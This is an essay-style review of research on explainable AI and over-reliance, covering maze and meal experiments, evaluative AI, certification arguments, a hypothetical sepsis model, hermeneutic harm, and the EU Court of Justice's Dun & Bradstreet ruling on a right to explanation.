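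Whether an explanation lets users check an answer depends on the question as much as on the explanation's format. If a highlighted sentence in a trusted source gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, the reader knows where he was born, but a few highlighted words of praise don't settle whether a film review is positive. Even answers about a maze can become harder to check when the question changes. A drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no path exists, and someone who wants to know which of three exits is nearest needs to see the shortest path to each.

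Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer. In the 24 tasks where they judged that the explanations did not, people given explained advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only three times, and in those three cases the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. In all five tasks where people could use the explanations to check the answer, including trivia questions and mazes, people given explained advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

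The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They also counted written reasons as verifiable in some tasks and not in others. The table therefore shows that their thesis fits past results, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Explanations can also help without showing whether the answer is correct. The examples that Chen and colleagues showed with the right answers attached helped people recognise cases where the AI was unreliable. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation sometimes exposes a glaring fault, but think this happens too rarely to help with most tasks.

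### When checking is worth the effort

People who are able to check an answer may still not do it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as the result of a choice, which people may make without noticing. They can accept the answer, check it, or solve the problem alone. Each option takes some time and effort and brings some benefit, such as money or professional success, and people tend to choose the one whose benefit seems greatest for the effort. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the task alone. If the explanation takes as long to follow as the task takes to do, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

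Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and whenever it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall. The first experiment used mazes of 10, 25 and 50 squares a side. On the small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and found the right one more often.

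In the second experiment, some participants saw the path as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, left, up, right"). On the medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the path drawn, and did about as badly as people who had no explanation. The list contained enough information to catch the error, but it was hard to follow. In a third, exploratory experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, to make errors as obvious as possible. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

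The fourth experiment varied the reward for being right. Its 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. This fits the account, because catching errors earns more at the higher rate. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, correcting every error instead of accepting every suggestion raises average earnings from 40 to 50 cents a maze at the higher rate, but adds only a fifth of a cent at the lower rate.

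The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning less with an explanation as well, and the researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice. People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

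These experiments give good evidence that the effort checking takes affects how much people check, but mazes are unusually favourable to explanations. The path contained everything needed to test the answer, and it exposed every error. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the highlighting common in other tasks is less complete, and that their task had low stakes and some participants enjoyed it. On a hospital ward, a list of attributions takes a clinician time to read and cannot settle whether the patient has sepsis. A prompt to repeat a doubtful blood pressure reading is a better use of that time.

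### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also discourage over-reliance by making it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with its confidence level. In the first forcing design, they had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

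| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient picked when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped them catch errors but left their overall accuracy almost unchanged. Judging from the averages, they did slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67% correct compared with 72%. When the AI was wrong about a meal, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show how much committing to an answer helps by itself. The third apartment experiment, in which everyone estimated the price first, provides some indirect evidence that it does help.

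The designs had other drawbacks. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, and they were best at catching errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits also varied with how much participants enjoy demanding mental work. In the half who enjoy it more, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%, while in the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. A hospital that adopted such a design might therefore give the most help to staff who already like to think a case through, while annoying many of them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

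### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A person who commits to an answer first still receives a single recommendation and the reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. Miller describes two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and points out the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster. Most explainable AI works like Bluster, and Miller calls AI that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

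Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. When a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

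The proposal is based on how experts think. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. A system that argues only for its own recommendation gives little help in looking for evidence against an early conclusion.

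Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions by people who are accountable for the result and have time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also describes it as best suited to experts in fields such as medicine and law. Miller admits that people might ignore the evidence, just as they ignore explanations, and may dislike the extra effort.

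Experiments have produced mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify houses as low, medium or high in price. People made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against each option than when they saw recommendations, or explanations alone. They also relied less on the AI, though they rejected slightly more correct advice.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found that letting people request evidence for and against an answer did not significantly improve their estimates. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some could click to see the evidence, while others were shown a recommendation, the evidence, both or neither. Those who could request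 the evidence made only superficial use of it.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who could explore evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The designs did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they affected which errors people made.

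To measure this, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart (*d′*) from how much evidence they need before they say yes (*c*):

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of true cases a person accepts, *F* is the share of false cases they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one clinician detects 70% of sepsis cases and wrongly suspects sepsis in 10% of other patients, while a colleague detects 90% and wrongly suspects it in 30%. Both have a *d′* of about 1.8, so they are equally good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. But *c* is 0.38 for the first and −0.38 for the second, who needs less evidence to diagnose sepsis.

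Compared with no AI, recommendations lowered *c* by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Benk and Miller regard the lower threshold as a bias that does not show up in measures of accuracy. But a lower threshold can be sensible when missing a case of sepsis does far more harm than treating a healthy patient.

Evaluative AI also does not specify where the evidence comes from. Kornowicz generated it by applying SHAP to a logistic regression and sorting the attributions into arguments for and against. A sepsis display built in the same way would list the ward code as evidence for sepsis, even after the ward's purpose had changed. The clinician would get no recommendation, but would still need to know which items on the list are informative about the patient.

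### Sources beside the answer

A chatbot can support its answers with documents that users can read. This is useful for fact-checking, because a good document may settle whether a claim is true. But people often don't read them. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources, although they clicked any links only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had selected reliable sources, so the links may have worked mainly as a sign of credibility.

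Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the documents on the same screen as the answer. Their 208 participants, recruited online, each assessed eight claims, such as one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty, and participants could click to reveal two documents it had based its verdict on. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

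One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third read text that only restated the verdict and the level of certainty. All three groups could open the documents.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
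| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Explanations made people less likely to read everything, but did not significantly change how often they used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants said comparing an explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the AI's reasoning.

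Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people assess the AI's output successfully with or without an explanation. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every group had access to the documents. Without a group that lacked access, it can't show how many errors the documents helped people catch. Participants also used more than a third of the wrong verdicts even though the evidence was one click away. The result on reading is firmer, although easy access may not be the only reason people opened so many documents. The task may have seemed more important than ordinary question answering, and the explanations referred to the documents directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, reprints the study as a chapter, so its findings on evidence and trust are not independent support.

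In early trials of the study, Warren and colleagues asked people to say whether each claim was true, without a time limit. Participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to it. If users have to read all the evidence anyway, the AI's verdict and explanation may save them little work, and the AI then helps by finding the documents.

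Users also need to check the documents. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the sources as reasonably reliable. Several participants found it hard to trust the documents without knowing who wrote them. Some looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics, so a false document full of numbers might have convinced them.

### Answers that users cannot check

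Fok and Weld borrow a list of conditions from research on how groups solve problems. A person who has found the right answer can demonstrate it to others if the group shares a way of describing the problem and has enough information to solve it, and if the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. The person must also have the ability, motivation and time to do so. An explanation of an AI output can fail because any one of these conditions is unmet. For example, a patient may not know enough medicine to assess a list of symptoms, or a doctor may lack a decisive test result.

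The sepsis score is hard to check mainly because the necessary information isn't available when the clinician has to decide. No bedside observation settles the diagnosis, and a blood culture takes too long. The clinician can check the readings behind the score, but the patient may not have sepsis even if every reading is correct. Likewise, an official can confirm that a defendant's record lists the right convictions without learning whether the defendant will commit another crime.

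Fok and Weld acknowledge this serious limit on their proposal. They think most of the tasks that researchers use to study explanations do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. Better design can make an existing check easier, but users still have no way to check a prediction about an outcome that nobody can yet observe.

### Verification and sensemaking

A person can verify an AI's path through a maze by following the line. This isn't sensemaking as Weick or Klein defines it, because the person has no surprise to explain and needs no account of how the maze or the AI works. A clinician can also make sense of an output without verifying it, for instance by deciding that an operation explains the patient's fever.

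In many tasks, however, people verify an answer by making sense of the evidence. The claim about windmills came from a misrepresented quotation. The original said that a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as went into it, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. To reject the claim, participants had to fit the documents into an account of where it had come from. Similarly, Miller bases evaluative AI on Klein's theory because a doctor who looks for evidence against a favoured diagnosis is questioning a frame. Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account also resembles how Russell and colleagues judge a representation, which is by the effort it saves.

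Verification is best understood as a third aim for explanations, alongside disclosure and sensemaking. It addresses the objection that sensemaking may only reassure users, because a check can show that a satisfying account is wrong. It also tests the answer directly, so it doesn't depend on the doubtful premise that a true account of how a model produced an output shows whether the output is right. But it cannot replace the other two aims. An engineer who confirms that one patient had sepsis still doesn't know that the model uses the ward code, and a clinician with a score that nobody can check still has to decide what it means for the patient.

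## Using outputs correctly without understanding them

A clinician who can neither check a sepsis score nor follow how the model produced it might still use it correctly. Doctors are in a similar position with many drugs. They prescribe paracetamol, for example, because tests and decades of experience have shown that it relieves pain, although researchers still don't fully understand how. If this is good practice with drugs, it may be good practice with models too. Correct use would then require neither disclosure nor sensemaking.

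### The argument from tested performance

The best-known version of this argument comes from London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors may use a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows, provided that good tests have shown it helps patients.
2. AI models should meet the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.
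3. Therefore, doctors may use a model that nobody can explain, provided that good tests have shown it helps patients.

Doctors explain their own decisions imperfectly, so London sees no reason to hold models to a higher standard. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument. There is also an argument from harm, which Buijsman (2026) summarises and then criticises in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Where medicine knows little about causes, the argument goes, a hospital that prefers an explainable model to a more accurate one will miss some patients' diseases and give others unnecessary tests.

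Before approving a drug, regulators want evidence that patients who take it do better than patients who don't, not just that it blocks an enzyme in the laboratory. By the same standard, a hospital would need a trial showing whether patients do better when clinicians see the sepsis model's scores, as well as data on how often the model was right about old records.

People who take an approved drug rarely read the trials. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that patients trust the drug because of the institutions that tested it, and that nobody would trust a drug if they thought the agency that approved it didn't care about patients' safety.

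### Certification in place of explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly 50 researchers, proposes such institutions for AI. It calls on the field to stop giving users post-hoc explanations of complex models. Instead, experts in medicine, finance or law would test models under standard protocols, certify those that perform well, and record their accuracy in different settings. Other users would rely on certified outputs as patients trust a doctor's prescription without knowing the pharmacology. The proposal keeps disclosure of models' internal workings for developers, who would go on studying them to find and fix faults.

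Part of the case for this change is a logical argument by Afroogh and colleagues that post-hoc explanation defeats itself. A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model of the black box. If it matches the black box completely, the black box was already readable and the second model was unnecessary. If it doesn't, someone has to explain how the two differ, which requires a third model, and so on without end.

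The second half of this argument fails because an incomplete explanation can be useful without a further one. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can use it without another map to explain the omissions. Fleisher makes the same point about scientific models in defending idealised explanations.

Afroogh and colleagues also consider whether having experts check the explanations would preserve the existing field. They reply that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation produces "expert-endorsed misinformation". But experts can test explanations for faithfulness, so they could also reject the unfaithful ones.

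A more serious difficulty is that the proposal combines two kinds of verification. Experts can certify a system from its record, or they can check each output before anyone relies on it. Clinicians can't check a forecast like the sepsis score in time, so they have to rely on certification alone, which is only as good as the record is at predicting how the model will do with the next patient.

### When the patients change

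Suppose a trial has certified the sepsis model. Of every 100 patients with a fever, low blood pressure and the ward code, 80 had sepsis, as the score predicts. The hospital then turns the ward into an orthopaedic ward, and after that only 62 of every 100 such patients have sepsis. The model still gives them a score of 80%. Only these patients score above 70%, the hospital's threshold for treatment within the hour, so the share of people treated under the rule who don't have sepsis rises from 20% to 38%.

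The hospital could discover this by keeping records, without knowing anything about the model's weights. But if the ward has ten such patients a month, staff would expect eight cases of sepsis in the first month and see about six. Chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in eight. After five months they would expect 40 cases and see about 31, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance, but by then the hospital would have treated 50 patients using inflated scores. Someone who knew that the model used the ward code could have warned staff on the day of the move.

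Afroogh and colleagues cite a similar failure, in which doctors relied too heavily on sepsis prediction models that came with explanations. The models later turned out to be detecting patterns in hospital workflow, not the disease. Afroogh and colleagues blame the explanations for the doctors' false confidence. The case is equally a problem for certification, because workflow can predict sepsis very well in a test and stop doing so when the hospital changes its routines.

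London's defenders can answer that drugs have the same limitation. A trial in adults does not show that a drug is safe for newborns, and regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. A certificate for a model would likewise cover only the conditions of the test, and a hospital that reorganised its wards would have to test the model again. The rule is sensible, but hospitals also change their staff, laboratory equipment and habits of ordering tests, and they can't repeat a trial each time, so they need some way to tell which changes matter. This is easier with paracetamol, since moving a ward doesn't alter how patients' bodies respond to the drug.

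Durán and Jongsma, whose work Buijsman discusses, define reliability more strictly, which partly addresses the problem. They require that a system be supported by expert knowledge as well as test results. Software that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would fail this standard even if it scored well on a test, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. Experts could object to the ward code on the same grounds, but only if they knew that the model used it. This version of the argument therefore still requires some disclosure to the people who certify the model, though it doesn't require explanations for clinicians.

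### What an average leaves out

The clinician also has to apply the certified score to one person. Suppose that, before the ward changed, 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 80% were sitting up and eating. Of those 20, 8 had sepsis, compared with 72 of the other 80. The score was accurate for the group as a whole, but a patient who was sitting up and eating had a 40% risk.

Similarly, a drug trial reports the average benefit, and a doctor still takes account of a patient's allergies. Before lowering the model's estimate, the clinician has to know that the model didn't already use whether the patient was eating as an input, because otherwise the adjustment would count the same fact twice. The clinician therefore needs a list of the model's inputs, but not necessarily its weights or an explanation of how it combines the inputs.

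But clinicians will seldom have a figure like the 40%, and their guesses may be worse than the score. When they have no good reason to think a patient is unusual, following the system with the better record may be the correct way to use it, as Fok and Weld's revised definition of appropriate reliance implies. The argument from tested performance is most convincing in these cases.

### Reasons that support a decision

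Babic and colleagues agree that people can trust a model without understanding it, but they don't think reliability is enough. A hospital might have a model that accurately predicts when patients will die. Neither the model's accuracy nor an explanation of how it made the predictions would settle whether the hospital should tell the patients, so the hospital needs a justification for its decision.

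Their account uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. The prospect of a test explains his donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. A model has no motives in the ordinary sense, so the counterpart of a motivating reason is whatever in its inputs and computation produced the output.

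Babic and colleagues say that post-hoc methods, which are meant to identify the motivating reasons for a model's output, usually fail to do so. They argue that this matters less than people think, because whether it is right to act on an output depends on the normative reasons for the decision, which people can assess without knowing what produced the output. They conclude that a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

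Similarly, an appeal court examines whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, without trying to find out what really moved the judge. Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, fully transparent program that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this program would trust it less. Understanding is therefore not sufficient for trust, and the paracetamol example shows that it isn't necessary either.

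Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, who wants to know why a program has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would be based on how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he could expect to live afterwards, and it might exclude any use of race or religion. Suppose the queue has 50 White patients in their fifties in poor health, followed by 50 Black patients in their twenties in good health, including Tom in position 57. Even without seeing the program's weights, people can tell that this order is hard to defend. But a lottery might have produced it fairly, and Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the results or both.

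A justification can still leave out what went wrong. Imagine two patients with the same fever and low blood pressure, and one free bed in intensive care. Patient A is on the ward whose code the model uses, and the model puts A's sepsis risk at 80%. Patient B is on a general ward, and the model puts B's risk at 62%. The hospital gives A the bed and says that A had a fever, low blood pressure and a high risk of sepsis. These are good reasons to give A a bed, but B had the same symptoms, and the risk scores differed only because of the ward code.

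Babic and colleagues could reply that a proper justification has to compare the patients, and that comparing the two records would reveal nothing to support the order. They also recommend looking at patterns. If a policy of treating the sickest led a hospital to refuse Black patients four times as often as White patients, the hospital should check whether the White patients really were sicker or whether its tests were missing illness in Black patients. This reply works for someone with access to many records, but it doesn't help a person who sees only their own case, such as the loan applicant in Martens and colleagues' example, whose bank concealed the role sex played in its decision.

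Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with the courts has an exception too. If the trial judge had taken a bribe, the appeal judge would want to know, however sound the written opinion was. What produced a decision can therefore matter even when there are good reasons for it. It also matters for future decisions, because good reasons for today's decision don't show that the model's decisions will be defensible after the ward has moved. Babic and colleagues rely on the model's reliability for that, so the problem of changing patients applies to their argument too.

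The meaning of "justifiability" is not settled. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) uses it to mean an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, which is closer to the sensemaking view. Babic and colleagues, who include Savulescu, want people to provide the justification. They doubt that software should, because the facts a model learns from can't determine which moral principle should take priority.

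### Decisions that people can explain

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but denies that an accurate model guarantees good ones. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the decision after seeing the model's output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates and did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. The more accurate system seems to have led them to make less effort.

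Outcomes also depend on whether anyone corrects mistakes. A person who challenges a decision may accept all the facts behind it but dispute the reasoning, and they can't do that if nobody can say what the reasoning was. Developers who don't know why a model failed find it harder to prevent the next failure. Buijsman therefore thinks that even people who care only about results have reason to want explanations.

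Other arguments concern fair treatment. Several philosophers hold that people should be able to plan their lives around the rules that affect them, argue their own case, and hold decision-makers to account. They think something is wrong when people lose these abilities, even if every decision would have been the same anyway.

The experiments on over- and under-reliance show that accurate advice can lead to bad decisions, but they don't show that explanations would prevent this, as Buijsman needs them to. Buijsman acknowledges that attributions and similar displays have done little to improve reliance, and suggests this is because they failed to make the models understandable. That may be true, but it makes the claim that real explanations would help hard to test, because one can always say that an explanation that didn't help wasn't a real one. Buijsman does cite a few studies in which explanations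 tailored to the task reduced over-reliance, including the maze experiments, where people could check the answer.

Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these problems, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. The conclusion is therefore milder than the paper's title. People must be able to explain the decision, but not necessarily the model. Whether they can explain the decision depends on the model's role.

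One of Buijsman's examples is a system for diagnosing sepsis that proposes hypotheses and suggests which further tests would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than giving a risk score. The clinician makes the diagnosis from the results of familiar tests and can explain it without mentioning the AI. At a health insurance company, an AI pays claims that it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Everyone whose claim is refused can therefore get reasons from a person. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each woman's images independently, and a warning from either led to further tests.

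These arrangements reduce the model's influence on the final decision without removing it. If the sepsis system doesn't suggest a test, the clinician may never order it, and the written diagnosis won't show the omission. A woman whom only the AI flagged can learn why the later tests did or did not find cancer, but perhaps not why she had to have them. Buijsman could answer that clinicians remain free to order other tests and that a recall is not a diagnosis. The first point assumes, as Buijsman notes, that clinicians keep the skill to decide which tests a patient needs.

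Buijsman and London still disagree about what to do when fairness and results conflict. Suppose a bare risk score saved more patients than the system that suggests tests. Buijsman's outcome-based argument would then favour the score, and only the arguments from fair treatment would count against it. Buijsman gives these arguments weight but does not say how many worse outcomes they could justify.

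### Hermeneutic harm

Suppose patient B scores 62%, below the hospital's threshold, so nobody starts antibiotics and B dies of sepsis. On the other ward, B would have scored 80% and been treated. The model may have performed well in its trial, and the threshold may save lives overall. B's family will still want to know why this happened, even though they don't use the model's outputs.

Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue in *Hidden Risks* that failing to make sense of such an event is itself an injury. They call it hermeneutic harm, the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, over a long period, to make sense of something that has happened in one's life. It usually adds to an earlier harm, as trauma may follow a mugging.

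The argument starts from psychological research on how people cope with shocks. When an event violates people's expectations about how the world works or how others should treat them, they either reinterpret the event or revise the expectations. If neither works, the continuing struggle hurts them. Rebera and colleagues cite relatives of murder victims in unsolved cases, who were frustrated when the justice system restricted their access to information and grieved longer as a result. They also quote Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was murdered under apartheid: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

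Their other premise is that AI makes such failures more common. Sometimes nobody can give a reason, as when a highly qualified job applicant learns only that a hiring system weighed a massive number of data points. A reason can also be useless to the person who receives it. In another of their cases, a bank rejects a business owner's loan application and sends her a huge data file she doesn't know how to open. If a manager had gone through the application with her, answered her objections and suggested other sources of credit, she might have been able to make sense of the refusal even if she thought the bank's criteria unfair. The manager's respect would have been part of what helped her.

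Better explanations would not always prevent the harm. Rebera and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because it calculates that braking would cause a pile-up. The pedestrian may understand the calculation perfectly and still be unable to accept being the subject of it. The car's design and training data need not be flawed, so the harm can occur even when a system works as intended.

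All the AI cases are invented, and the evidence about grief comes from settings that don't involve AI, so we don't know how often AI causes this kind of harm. People also make decisions without explaining them, and some of those affected cope by attributing the decisions to bad luck. Rebera and colleagues don't deny either point and claim only that the spread of AI increases the risk. This is plausible where AI replaces someone who could have given reasons.

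A harder problem is that Rebera and colleagues treat truth as secondary. They hold that an account can help someone make sense of an event if it is coherent and fits their wider beliefs. By that standard, the hospital could tell B's family that the infection had moved too fast for anyone to stop it. They might find this easier to live with than the fact that a patient with the same symptoms on another ward would have received antibiotics.

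Rebera and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on explanations that suit people psychologically would make it easier to deceive and manipulate them. They also note that wildly false accounts tend to clash with what people already believe. But the hospital's story is not wildly false, and the family might never discover the truth. The family has an interest in an account they can accept, but also in not being deceived about why B died. The hospital can give them an honest account only if someone there knows that the ward code made the difference.

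## What European law requires to be explained

European Union law entitles some people to an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them. Judges and legislators have therefore had to decide whether the explanation should disclose how the system works or help the person respond to the decision. The two main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, and the AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to the risks they pose.

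### Meaningful information about the logic involved

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

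Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law. The case that would settle the question was *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In his September 2024 opinion on it, Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advises the EU's highest court, listed nine publications with differing positions (Richard de la Tour, 2024). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi state in the title of one that the GDPR contains no such right.

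An earlier judgment, from December 2023, widened the group of companies that may owe an explanation. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. An agency whose scores determine who gets a contract therefore cannot avoid Article 22 on the grounds that another company issued the refusal.

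### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts. Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman, known as CK, whom a mobile phone company refused a contract for €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as unable to afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court and argued that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which included a score and the statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible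 for enforcing the decision, declined to do so because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had added nothing since the decision.

CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, even though the phone company had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. The agency's account of its assessment was apparently untrue.

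The court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to hand over. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used (such as CK's date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different people receive the same value. With these, CK could have recalculated her score. But many formulas can produce the same number for one person, so a match would not prove that the agency had used this one. The expert therefore also wanted details of other people (at least 25, according to Richard de la Tour) whom the agency had scored by the same rule at around the same time. A false formula would be unlikely to reproduce all their scores.

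This is the disclosure view applied to a credit score. Disclosure would have let CK test the explanation as well as read it, but it would also have revealed the agency's method and other people's finances. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required such disclosure.

### The procedure actually applied

In February 2025 the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The court reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. An organisation must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

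The judges held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. But organisations can't use complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data were used in the decision. The judges added that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell someone how far a change in those data would have led to a different result.

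Suppose an agency awards points for age, address and sex, and recommends refusing anyone with fewer than 50. A woman receives 20, 10 and 12 points, a total of 42. The agency could tell her that an address in another district would have earned 20 points instead of 10, bringing her total to 52. If being a man would have earned 22 points instead of 12, the agency would have to tell her that too, because her sex was among the data it used. The bank that Martens and colleagues imagine, which conceals the role of sex, would not meet this standard.

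The ruling partly supports both sides. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of typical bad debtors would not be enough, however clear. But the explanation must also help someone who wants to contest a decision, which is close to Ehsan and Riedl's test of actionability. The judges objected to a complex formula supplied on its own, but they did not forbid formulas, and a three-line scoring rule might even be the clearest explanation available. Richard de la Tour had noted that a company may volunteer its algorithm if it adds an explanation that people can follow.

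### Who can tell whether the explanation is true

CK's case began with a false account, so the Vienna court also asked whether the information had to be detailed enough for her to check it. Richard de la Tour thought it did. In his view, people must be able to verify that the stated method and criteria led to the result, and they should also learn how much weight each criterion had. But he saw no duty to disclose algorithms, which he considered too technical for most people. The expert disagreed, believing that nobody could check the explanation without the formula.

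The CJEU did not adopt his requirement. The judges said that people can check whether their personal data are correct through the general right of access. CK could use the same right to obtain the profile that the agency had made for the phone company, and the agency would have to explain why it differed from the result it had reported to her. But the judges did not say that an explanation must contain enough information for its recipient to verify the logic.

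This leaves a gap between what organisations must explain and what people can find out. CK could tell something was wrong because her glowing report did not fit with the refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score with invented reasons, the explanation would have fit everything she knew. She would have had no reason to question it, as with other explanations that are easy to understand but false.

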